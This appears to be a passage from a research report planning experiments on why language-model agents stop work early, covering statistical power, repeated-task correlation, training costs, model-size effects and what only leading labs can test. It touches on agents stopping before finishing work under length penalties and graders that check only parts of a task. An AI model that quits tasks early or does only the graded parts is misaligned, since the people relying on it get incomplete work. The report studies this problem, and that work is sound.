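Repeating the experiment with different effort settings and context windows would test two more possible causes of early stopping. If low effort is responsible, having the model continue should improve its work less at high effort. If the context limit is responsible, the stopping point should move when the window changes. Any early stopping that remains probably comes from the model rather than its settings, but the experiment wouldn't show which stage of training produced it.

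### How many trials are enough

Suppose researchers want to distinguish a success rate of 94% from one of 84%, the figures from the spelling task. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of independent trials needed for each model is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.94 × 0.06 + 0.84 × 0.16) / (0.94 − 0.84)² ≈ 150.

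The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen false-positive risk and power. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does this kind of calculation. With 100 trials per model, as in the spelling test, the power is only about 63%.

The number of trials needed also depends on what researchers want to learn. The spelling test used one text, so even 10,000 trials would only show how the two models handle that text. To learn about spelling tasks in general, researchers need many texts.

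Running each task several times is a poor substitute for using more tasks. Suppose researchers run 10 tasks 15 times each, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average is then 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2 times what it would be for independent trials, so the 150 attempts give only as much information as about 29 independent ones. Using 150 different tasks once each would avoid the problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that a study by Messing found typical evaluations give standard errors 40–60% too small.

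Giving both models the same tasks usually helps, because differences in difficulty then affect them equally. In the best case, where the weaker model never succeeds on a task that the stronger one fails, the number of tasks needed falls from 150 to about 70.

Training runs vary too. Lee and colleagues did two runs with the same penalty, and only one collapsed. Researchers need to train several models with a penalty and several without, because a difference between just one of each could be due to chance, however many test questions they use.

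### Cost, model size and access

The checkpoint comparison costs little because it only requires running models that are already trained. The other experiments are affordable at small scale. Ettinger and colleagues price an hour on an H100, an Nvidia AI processor, at $2. Their 7-billion-parameter model trained at 7,700 tokens per second on each processor. If a 1-billion-parameter model trained seven times as fast, 100 billion tokens would take about 515 processor-hours. Three runs on each of the four textbook corpora would then cost about $12,000.

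In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, the slowest run in each setting took at least 576 processor-hours. If every run in the reinforcement learning experiment took 576 processor-hours, three runs of all 18 combinations would cost about $62,000 at $2 per processor-hour. Training agents with long trajectories would cost more, since generating rollouts takes most of the computing. The full training of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at the same price, so few groups could repeat these experiments at that size.

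Results from small models may also not hold for large ones. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how much each training stage narrowed the range of stories that OLMo 2 wrote. Fine-tuning had the larger effect in the 7-billion-parameter model, a drop of 42.3% against 20.5% for DPO, but DPO had the larger effect in the 13-billion-parameter model, at 25.6% against 14.9% for fine-tuning. An experiment on length should therefore use at least two sizes, and a result that reverses between them shouldn't be extended to larger models.

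Only the companies that train the leading models can test those models' training directly. They know which length penalties they used, which parts of each task their graders checked, and how long the context windows were during training. They also have checkpoints from each stage and the models' full reasoning, which they often hide from users. A company could repeat its last stage of reinforcement learning without the length penalty, or with graders that check randomly chosen parts of each task, and compare how often the resulting agents stop before finishing the work. It could publish those rates without releasing the models.
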